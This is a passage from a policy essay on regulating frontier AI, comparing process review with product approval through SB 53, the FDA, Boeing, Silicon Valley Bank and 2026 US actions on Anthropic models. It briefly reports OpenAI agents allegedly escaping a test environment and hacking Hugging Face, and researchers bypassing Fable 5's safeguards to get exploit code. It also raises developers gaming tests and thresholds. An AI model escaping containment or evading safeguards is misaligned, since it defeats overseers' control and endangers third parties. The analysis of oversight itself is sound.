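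This time the attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law. He sued in November. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

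The complaint alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public it kept these tests under strict control. None of these allegations has been proved. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its business practices and to impose penalties. If the case goes to trial, a judge may have to decide whether OpenAI's precautions were good enough, a question SB 53 mostly leaves to the developer.

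In August, with only days left in the legislative session, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Under the proposal, developers would have to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That description closely fits the Hugging Face hack, but it would leave out an agent that damaged the developer's own systems or used someone else's computers without taking any secrets.

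California passed related laws instead. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). On November 18, four months after the hack, his administration published its recommendations, which include wider incident reporting, but the state was still considering how to close the gap.

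### Have the laws changed any decisions?

No public evidence shows that a developer delayed, restricted or cancelled a release because one of these laws required it to. The visible effects are mostly documents, such as the framework OpenAI wrote in May for California and the EU. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* notes that much of SB 53 puts into law what the major companies already said they did. Making those practices law could still be useful if it stops the companies from quietly giving them up, but nobody would see a decision change.

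At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state doesn't require an audit that would show whether companies comply.

The clearest change in a developer's behaviour followed an accident, and no process law required it. After the July hack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. The Next Web reported in August that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

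It is too early to conclude that the laws don't work. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months and the Commission's powers for four, and New York's law hasn't taken effect. Some effects may also be hidden, because a company would have little reason to announce that it had changed its mind. For example, developers regularly send California confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and an executive who knows that an official will read the summary may decide differently.

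Researchers could roughly estimate SB 53's effect by scoring the frameworks again and comparing the developers it covers with those below its revenue and computing thresholds. If the median score rose from 20% to 35% among covered companies and from 15% to 20% among the others, the law might explain ten of the fifteen points that covered companies gained. The EU code would make this estimate less reliable because it applies to some companies in both groups.

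Even a clear result would show only that the documents had improved. To find out whether decisions changed, researchers would need to know whether companies more often held back or restricted models that had crossed the companies' own thresholds after the law took effect. Decision records would contain this information, but none of these laws requires companies to publish them.

### The defence of "trust but verify"

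Supporters of SB 53 see it as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Singer, Bateman and colleagues, a team convened by the Carnegie Endowment, defended this idea in *Trust but Verify* (November 2026). The title is a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after he vetoed SB 1047. *Trust but Verify* starts from the problem that if a government acts before it understands a fast-moving technology, it may lock in rules that don't work, but if it waits for better evidence, the harm may come first.

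They think SB 53 eases the dilemma. The companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the supporting evidence. Officials can then check the companies' claims and use what they learn to write better rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours free markets, agrees that regulation should start with compulsory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

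Singer and colleagues don't think SB 53 is enough. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They also argue that the law's success depends on choices the state has yet to make, such as how detailed a framework must be. One of the writers now works at Anthropic, another now works at the state office that receives incident reports, and a member of the advisory group has since joined OpenAI.

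This is a persuasive argument for collecting evidence before writing detailed rules. It is less persuasive as a defence of SB 53 in its present form, because the law relies much more on trust than on verification. The law was meant to produce evidence about incidents like the July hack, yet the state had no right to a report about it. When the Midas Project questioned the GPT-5.3-Codex release, no independent auditor was responsible for determining who was right. Illinois's audit requirement addresses the second weakness, and the first audits should show whether companies follow their frameworks.

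Newsom's administration now recommends that California set minimum safety standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under its proposals, the state could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Most of these recommendations would need new legislation. If the legislature adopted them, California would have moved in about two years from a law that let each company set its own acceptable level of risk to a version of the combined approach.

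## What medicine, aviation, banking and pollution control show

California's law has been in force for less than a year, but regulators in older industries have used both forms of oversight for decades. Investigators have studied some of the failures in detail. Nobody assigned the forms of oversight at random, so these cases can suggest where each tends to go wrong but can't prove which is better.

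### Certifying a company in place of its products

In 2017 the FDA, which reviews medical devices as well as drugs, began to test whether it could judge the makers of medical software rather than review everything about each product. Software companies change their products constantly, and the law behind the FDA's device reviews dates from 1976. In the pilot, called Pre-Cert, officials appraised how a company designed, tested and maintained its software. The FDA hoped to give companies that did well a shorter review of each product, and perhaps no review of the least risky ones.

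Nine companies, including Apple and Roche, took part in the FDA's Pre-Cert pilot. The FDA stopped at nine because a federal agency that wants the same information from ten or more parties needs the White House budget office's approval. It ended the pilot in September 2022, and its report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), gives mostly legal reasons. The FDA could try the approach only on products that used its route for new types of device, and few did. Any special rules it set for one of those products would also have applied to similar products from companies outside the pilot. It couldn't require the companies to provide extra information, and concluded that it would need a new law to run the programme properly. At least one expert had warned it about this early on, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*.

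Legal obstacles don't show that certifying companies is a bad idea, but the FDA also found a practical limit to it. A regulator can check some facts about a company once, such as how it tests its code, because they apply to all its products. Other facts, such as whether a product diagnoses patients correctly or can be hacked, vary from product to product. The FDA concluded that appraising a company could not replace product-by-product reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It needed more work before it could identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough.

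Similarly, a regulator of AI developers could learn from one examination how a company handles objections from its safety staff, but not whether the filters on a particular model work.

In the pilot, the FDA learned more from a company's measurements, such as how often it had to withdraw an update, than from its written procedures alone. The FDA regarded companies as more mature if they could point to a specific occasion when those measurements had led them to change a product. It collected 250 possible measures, but it had not fixed its criteria before the first appraisals, and the results were too vague to support a regulatory decision. The officials reviewing products found short summaries of the appraisals least useful and had more questions after reading them.

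Every product in the pilot still went through the ordinary review. That protected patients, but it means nobody knows whether products from certified companies would have been as safe without it. The FDA was also judging whether its own reviews were necessary, but its conclusion is believable because it had wanted the new approach to work. It now favours using appraisals of companies to shorten product reviews and focus them on what the appraisals can't reveal.

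### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is an approval regulator because it must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. But it lets some of a manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work. The FAA made the final decision, but it depended on Boeing's process for most of the evidence.

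The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had first designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and increased how far it could move part of the tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA test pilots knew about this change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently.

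In its final report on the Boeing 737 MAX (2020), the House Transportation Committee described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS acted unexpectedly. The pilot called the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the session, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

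The committee also found something close to a bundled decision. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required the airline's pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. Drawing attention to new flight software would have made that requirement more likely. In 2013 Boeing staff discussed presenting MCAS as part of an older system, partly to avoid extra training and certification work. A certification engineer had no reason to read the Southwest contract, and could have found the danger without it by asking what would happen if the sensor failed. But reading it would have shown the engineer which of Boeing's statements to check first.

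The official investigators disagreed about delegation. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures and that the delegation system was sound. The House committee thought the FAA had failed to oversee Boeing properly, and in December 2020 Congress tightened the rules on what manufacturers must disclose and what the FAA may delegate.

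A closer review of the design would probably have caught the reliance on one sensor, provided that FAA engineers saw the final version of MCAS. But the FAA also had a single decision to review after the first crash, when the danger was clear: whether the aircraft should keep flying. In December 2018 the agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the flights continue while Boeing worked on the software, relying on reminders to pilots about what to do, and the second crash came three months later.

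Good process reviewers would also have had problems to find. In a November 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who did the FAA's work, 39% of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it. An examiner who saw those figures and then asked how design changes reached the FAA might have discovered that the certification engineers didn't know about the new MCAS. The case is therefore a strong argument against letting a company supply nearly all the evidence under either form of oversight. It is a weaker argument against process review, because the FAA had delegated the work without closely examining how Boeing did it.

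### Silicon Valley Bank

American bank supervisors, to whom Amodei compared his embedded evaluators, have more experience of process review than almost anyone. They read a bank's internal reports, question its managers, and rate its management along with its finances. If they find problems, they can formally require the bank to fix them, and they can lower its ratings and take enforcement action.

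Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. Most of its deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full, and many came from technology companies. It invested much of the money in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it was selling securities and needed to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10, the day California closed it.

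The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision that April. Two chapters, the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* and the more detailed *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, show how much the examiners knew:

| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to mid-2021 | The bank's risk management had repeated weaknesses | Rated its management satisfactory |
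| November 2021 | Its stress tests and emergency funding plans were inadequate | Issued six findings |
| May 2022 | Its board oversight, risk programme and internal audit were inadequate | Issued three urgent findings, and lowered the management rating in August |
| August and September 2022 | Its own stress tests showed that it could run short by $18 billion within 30 days and $23 billion within 90 | Went on treating its liquidity as adequate |
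| October 2022 | It changed the assumptions in the 30-day test, which cut the cash it appeared to need by about $13 billion | Planned to examine the change in 2023 |
| November 2022 | Three yearly examinations had noted weaknesses in how it handled interest-rate risk | Issued their first formal finding on the subject |

The examiners made two mistakes. For years they discounted signs of bad management because the bank was profitable and nothing had gone wrong yet. Later they criticised how the bank managed its liquidity but did not conclude that it might run out of cash. Even in January and February 2023, they raised concerns only about its practices, not about the money it had available.

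When the bank's model showed too much interest-rate risk in April 2022, the bank adopted a poorly supported assumption that depositors would leave their money in place for longer. This lowered the reported risk, but the bank still held the same securities. An AI developer could do something similar by revising a test after its model fails it, which is why process reviewers want companies to commit to their criteria in advance.

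Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as a typical similar bank, according to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse*. Some of the findings, listed by the Federal Reserve, concerned how the bank oversaw outside suppliers and monitored its compliance tests. These criticisms may have been fair, but they had little to do with the collapse. Meanwhile, supervisors put off a review of interest-rate risk from 2022 to late 2023 to make room for other examinations, which Kitco (2023) lists among the findings of the review of the collapse. The Federal Reserve's inspector general also concluded that examiners should have looked closely at how rising rates would affect the bank's securities, according to Banking Exchange's *Federal Reserve Should Have Scrutinized SVB’s Interest Rate Risk*.

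Reviewing the bank's major decisions might not have saved it. In March 2022 it began to remove hedges, investments that would have protected some of its income if interest rates rose. A regulator with a veto could have blocked this, but its examiners had not yet issued any findings on interest-rate risk and might well have approved it.

A firm minimum standard had a better chance, and one already existed. From July 2022 the bank had to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of stress, and it apparently didn't. The supervisors accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational" because it concerned how quickly the bank could turn its securities into cash, which the bank failed to do fast enough in March.

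The supervisors therefore had all the parts of a combined system (routine examinations, a substantive standard and the power to intervene), but they intervened too late. The Federal Reserve blamed a culture in which supervisors sought consensus and kept collecting evidence. It also blamed policies, adopted around the time Congress relaxed the rules for mid-sized banks in 2018, that required supervisors to have more proof before they acted.

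### A dispute over what bank examiners should look at

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve changed its instructions to bank examiners, telling them to put "material financial risks" first and not to be distracted by processes and documents that pose no material risk to the bank (Aiken and Williams, 2025, *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*). It also told them to give the quality of management no more weight than the other parts of a bank's rating. If a bank's internal auditors have a satisfactory rating, the Federal Reserve expects examiners to generally accept their word that the bank has fixed a problem.

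When the Federal Reserve (2025) published the memo on November 18, Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, said it was meant to sharpen the focus of supervision, not narrow it. She can reasonably cite Silicon Valley Bank in support. Examiners who had ranked the bank's problems by potential losses would probably have started with its securities, and could have left the finding about outside suppliers for later.

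An update in April 2026 raised the standard of proof. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) allows a formal finding about a bank's safety only if a problem would create "a significant probability of significant harm" to its finances, or has already caused such harm. Enforcement over an unsafe practice requires an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm", where abnormal means substantially higher than significant. If a bank reports its own problem and promptly starts to fix it, examiners will normally make only a nonbinding observation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), welcomed the update and expects the numerical tests the Federal Reserve is developing to make examiners' judgments more consistent.

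Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who had led the 2023 review, gave the opposing view on the day the first memo came out. In *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* (2025), he argued that bad management usually shows up in unclear responsibility for risks, or in warnings that don't reach the people in charge, before it causes a shortage of capital or cash, so examiners who wait for financial harm will act too late. He also objected to relying on internal auditors. The regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had tried something similar, and its inspector general criticised the practice in 2018.

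Barr cited two statistical studies. Gaul and Jones (2021) found that examiners' ratings of a bank's management help predict its later risk and performance. That supports him, although examiners know a bank's finances when they rate its managers, so the rating may partly reflect those. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra attention from supervisors, so how much a bank gets depends partly on the size of the other banks in its district. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) used this to compare similar banks across districts, and found that the closely supervised ones took less risk and were just as profitable. This is good evidence that supervision works, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from supervisors examining a bank's processes rather than its finances.

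Applying the 2026 standard to Silicon Valley Bank gives a rough test of the change. In May 2022 examiners issued urgent findings about the bank's board, risk programme and internal auditors. That summer, officials agreed that the bank's safety did not appear to be threatened, so under the new standard they might have been able to issue only nonbinding observations. By September a possible shortfall of $23 billion would probably have met the standard, but the old rules already allowed supervisors to act on the shortfall, and they hadn't. The new standard would have weakened the early response without giving supervisors new powers later, though clearer priorities might have made them more willing to use the powers they had.

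The causes of Silicon Valley Bank's failure are still disputed. The Federal Reserve hired a firm called Starling Trust Sciences to review the failure again, saying the 2023 review was rushed and limited in scope (Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*). In its initial findings, in September 2026, Starling blamed a "culture of risk aversion" among supervisors rather than deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, describes the findings as a reassessment of three earlier government reviews. A June letter on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website alleges a conflict of interest, because Randal Quarles, who oversaw the deregulation as vice chair for supervision from 2017 to 2021, had chaired another Starling report.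 Barr and Bowman also have a stake in the dispute, since the 2023 review was Barr's and Bowman voted for the deregulation it criticised.

Bowman and Barr do agree that supervisors saw trouble at Silicon Valley Bank and failed to stop it. Bowman now says supervisors knew the bank's main weaknesses at least nine months before it failed (EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says*). A regulator of AI developers could guard against this by setting a time limit in advance for resolving serious findings. If a finding were still open at the deadline, a senior official would have to either restrict the company or sign a statement explaining why not.

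### Making factories plan

The best statistical evidence for management-based regulation comes from pollution control. In the 1990s, 14 American states had laws requiring factories to study how they used toxic chemicals and to plan how to use or release less. The laws generally did not specify which changes a factory should make, and most did not require it to carry out its plan.

Lori Bennear (2007) tested these laws in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* Using yearly reports from about 31,000 manufacturing plants, she compared plants in states that required planning with plants in states that didn't, before and after the laws took effect. This design removes fixed differences between the two groups and national trends that affected both. She found that the laws cut reported toxic releases to nearly 30% below what they would have been without the laws. Plants under the laws were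 also more likely to report taking steps to prevent pollution.

The effect seems to have lasted only about six years. Plants may have run out of cheap improvements, or managers may have come to treat the plan as a form to fill in.

The study has other limits. The states chose to pass these laws, and those that did may also have been putting pressure on polluters in other ways. The plants reported their own releases, by weight rather than toxicity. They had to report a chemical only if they used more than a set amount, so a plant just above that threshold could cut its use slightly and stop reporting, and its releases would seem to fall to zero. Bennear later found that this problem could explain a substantial part of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

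It is also unclear how far the result applies to AI. A factory that wastes less of an expensive chemical saves money, so a planning law may work by making managers notice savings they had overlooked. An AI developer that plans carefully may find some cheap safeguards too, but if it finds that it ought to delay a profitable release, a duty to plan gives it no reason to delay. Bennear compared plants that had to plan with plants that didn't, but both groups already had to obey limits on some kinds of pollution. Her study therefore suggests that planning can add to such limits, but not that it can replace them.

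A 1996 federal food safety rule made American meat plants identify the hazards at each step of production and plan how to control them. Cases of some foodborne illnesses fell afterwards, but the rule also set limits on salmonella, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't show which part helped.

In the first round of tests at Supreme Beef, a Texas company, 47% of samples contained salmonella, against a limit of 7.5%. After the plant failed a third round, the Agriculture Department tried to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed it. A federal appeals court ruled in 2001 that the department could not do this on the basis of the tests alone, because the law let it act against insanitary conditions in a plant, and the bacteria might have arrived with the meat. A legislature that wants an AI regulator to enforce a minimum safety standard should therefore say in the law that the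 regulator can stop a model for failing the standard, even if nobody can show what the company did wrong.

### How frontier AI differs

Bennear could measure the effect of planning laws because she had data on 31,000 plants. Stelling and colleagues had only twelve AI companies to score. If half of them were under a new law and two of those six became much safer, researchers would struggle to tell whether the law was responsible. But with so few companies, a regulator could keep a permanent team at each developer and have another team test every major release, which would be impractical with 31,000 plants.

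Accident data is just as scarce for frontier AI. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, which is why the FAA could estimate how many more 737 MAX aircraft would crash. Drug regulators can count side effects, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that many are common enough in trials for ordinary statistics to work. If AI developers made 50 major releases without a catastrophe, that would be strong evidence only against a risk above about 6% per release. To show with the same confidence that the risk was below 0.1%, the figure in the March example, they would need about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe. A regulator can therefore learn very little from a good safety record about the dangers it most wants to prevent.

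This weakens both forms of oversight. A regulator reviewing a release can't check the estimated risk against past disasters, and one reviewing a process can't show that companies with good procedures have fewer disasters. Both need to learn from smaller failures. American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA since 1976, so investigators can look for patterns before anyone dies. The AI industry has near misses too, such as the July attack on Hugging Face, but no comparable system for collecting them.

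Carpenter and Ezell also note that drug companies find it hard to sell a product in secret, because patients want their insurers to pay for it and insurers rely on lists of recognised drugs. An AI developer can profit from a model without selling it, by using it internally to do research or write software. A rule that applies only when a product reaches the market would therefore miss more in AI than it does in medicine.

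AI also changes faster than these regulators work. The FDA's pilot lasted five years. The Federal Reserve lowered Silicon Valley Bank's rating nine months after its first serious findings about the bank's liquidity. OpenAI, by comparison, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and a successor in November. Coglianese and Crum observe that regulators have to generalise, which is easier when products and their risks stay fairly stable. Fast change is a reason to favour process review, since a company's habits probably change more slowly than its models. But the FDA's experience suggests that each model would still need some testing, and the tests would need updating nearly as often as the models.

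All these regulators also learned from failures that the public could survive. The 737 MAX crashes led to a redesign of MCAS and a new law. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the government protected the bank's depositors and had years to argue about the causes. If a single AI disaster could kill millions of people, a regulator can't rely on disasters to reveal the flaws in its system. It would do better to look for them in advance, for instance by planting faults to test its own examiners, and to keep more than one kind of check in case one fails.

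## Which form of oversight is easier to abuse

The FAA and the Federal Reserve failed mostly because their staff knew too little or acted too late. Officials can also deliberately misuse their powers to help a friend, punish a critic or benefit themselves. Public choice theory applies to them as much as to the companies they oversee, because an official has a budget to defend, superiors to please and perhaps a later career in the industry. Officials can therefore make an approval part of a deal about something else, just as people inside a company can with a release date.

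### Capture and extraction

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and has it "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A rule that adds a few dollars to every air ticket costs each passenger too little to be worth fighting, but it is worth millions to each airline, so only the airlines lobby. Economists call the result regulatory capture. One of the main things an industry wants from regulation is protection from newcomers. Stigler pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a new major airline start up since 1938.

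In *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (1987), Fred McChesney described a different kind of deal, in which officials can threaten to harm an industry and collect something for holding back. In one of his examples, Congress told the Federal Trade Commission to regulate used-car dealers, and the commission wrote a rule that would have made them disclose known defects. The dealers gave money to congressional campaigns, and in 1982 Congress vetoed the rule. Such a threat can work without anyone carrying it out, so outsiders may see nothing unusual.

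An official who can delay a release can extract larger concessions from a company than one who can only publish a critical report on its procedures, especially just before a launch the company has already promised to customers. Suppose a six-week delay would cost the company $10 million, and the official privately thinks the model is safe. If the company sees a 30% chance that he will delay the release anyway, it should be willing to give up anything worth less than $3 million to prevent that, however safe or dangerous the model is. If a critical report would cost the company $1 million in lost business, the same 30% chance would get the official a concession worth at most $300,000.

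### Two months of American interventions

Events in the United States in 2026 show how much officials can do with such a power, even when Congress hasn't created it. President Trump's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary testing framework. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covered. Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom developers and officials would choose together.

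The 30-day period was a compromise. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a lobbying firm. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the period ends when the trusted partners get the model, not when the public does. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does, or define who counts as a trusted partner.

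The order also includes a limited disclaimer that its section on testing does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. But another clause leaves agencies with the powers they already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations that defend software against attack. On the evening of June 12, the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model in any country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched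 both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

On June 26, Lutnick let certain partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the restrictions on both models on June 30, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

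OpenAI had meanwhile planned an open launch of GPT-5.6. On June 26 it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had requested it. There was no published order that OpenAI could have challenged. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

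The agencies finished the testing framework that summer. A White House official confirmed this on August 3 but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Large companies have read it, while open-source developers were mostly left out, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for a copy (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On October 30 the government told the group it would withhold all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*). Outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers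 from sharing models with other governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

### The security case

The government had a real danger to worry about. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model behind safeguards, so anyone who got around the safeguards might have gained those abilities. Amazon researchers had found a method that got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Lutnick's letter mentioned a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The law firm Mayer Brown doubts parts of the letter's legal basis but thinks this fear was grounded in fact.

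On June 12 officials may not have known how far Amazon's method could reach, and a pause was easier to reverse than a successful cyberattack. They also relaxed the restrictions in stages, and organisations that defend critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back first. Anthropic then worked with the government on a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Government testers examined the old and new safeguards. The intervention therefore produced a stronger safeguard, although the new filter also blocks more harmless requests. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government had assessed the risk itself and that a phone call was not the reason it acted.

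Testing before a launch has a similar rationale, since it lets defenders repair flaws before attackers can use the same model to find them. A White House spokeswoman called the June 2 order a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Officials could also defend some of the secrecy, because a developer that knew the exact tests might train a model to score just below the threshold. The Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the new system, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

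### The critics' case

Critics say the evidence was too weak to justify withdrawing a product used around the world. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials described the evidence only orally. The company tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the exploit from Amazon's report. American and British government testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and no tester had found a method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, and they don't rule out that someone could have extended Amazon's method to something worse.

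The legal basis was unusual too. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department had advised that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or code, was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have that power. One of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, yet the letter covered foreigners everywhere. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, although they would review an ordinary licence application, and said the law didn't require them to.

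The Center for American Progress argues that the June interventions and the secret framework amount to licensing. That is literally true of the Anthropic letter, which required a licence. For GPT-5.6, it depends on what officials would have done if OpenAI had refused, which nobody outside the government knows. The Center worries that a president could approve an ally's model and hold back a rival's, or give one political party early access before an election. Nobody has reported either abuse, but Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they avoid the voluntary route. His remark resembles McChesney's threat, though an official who only wanted dangerous models tested might say the same thing.

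### The dispute over defence work

Some observers suspect that the June letter was part of a larger conflict. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, but its terms prohibited using them for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use an emergency production law to compel it to supply the models without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

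In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found that the department's stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. The day after the company was formally designated a risk, an official had emailed it to say the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

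A federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result in a related case on September 25, when it voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion from the department's supply chain under a 2018 law. The court found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026)). The government says the two cases concern separate actions under different statutes (MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026)). The courts have therefore not settled whether the department's security concern was genuine.

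Hegseth's February ultimatum is a well-documented attempt to extract a concession with a threat, but he was acting as a customer, not a safety regulator. No public document connects the ultimatum with the Commerce Department's June letter. People infer a connection because the government had punished Anthropic less than four months before the letter, and because Lutnick singled out the company without publishing his reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports the connection as speculation.

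There is also evidence against a connection. Amazon's report offers another explanation for the timing. Other parts of the government had been discussing joint work on Mythos with Anthropic since April. OpenAI, which had signed its own contract for classified defence work, also had to limit a release. The Commerce Department lifted its controls while Anthropic was still fighting the Department of War in court, so if officials meant the letter to win that dispute, they gave up before it was resolved. They could have wanted to punish the company without expecting a concession, but there is little evidence for that.

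When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important models, report serious ways around its safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work toward a common security standard. It described these as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and nobody has shown that Lutnick demanded them. Even if he did, earlier testing would address the danger behind his letter, whereas a demand to drop the ban on autonomous weapons would not.

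American courts use a similar distinction for building permits. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a state agency would let a couple build a larger beach house only if they let the public walk across their beach. The agency worried that the house would block the view of the sea from the road. The Supreme Court rejected the condition because letting people walk along the beach would not help anyone see the sea from the road. Congress could apply the same test to AI by requiring any condition on a release to reduce the danger that justified holding the release back.

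### Which faults come from reviewing one model at a time

Lutnick never published a rule that explained why Fable 5 had to go while other models stayed. At least three rules were possible:

| Possible rule | Fable 5 | The eight models in Anthropic's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No public model may produce the exploit in Amazon's report. | Must go | Must go |
| No public model may give attackers more help than existing models, even if they get past its safeguards. | Could stay, if Amazon's method reached nothing worse | Could stay |
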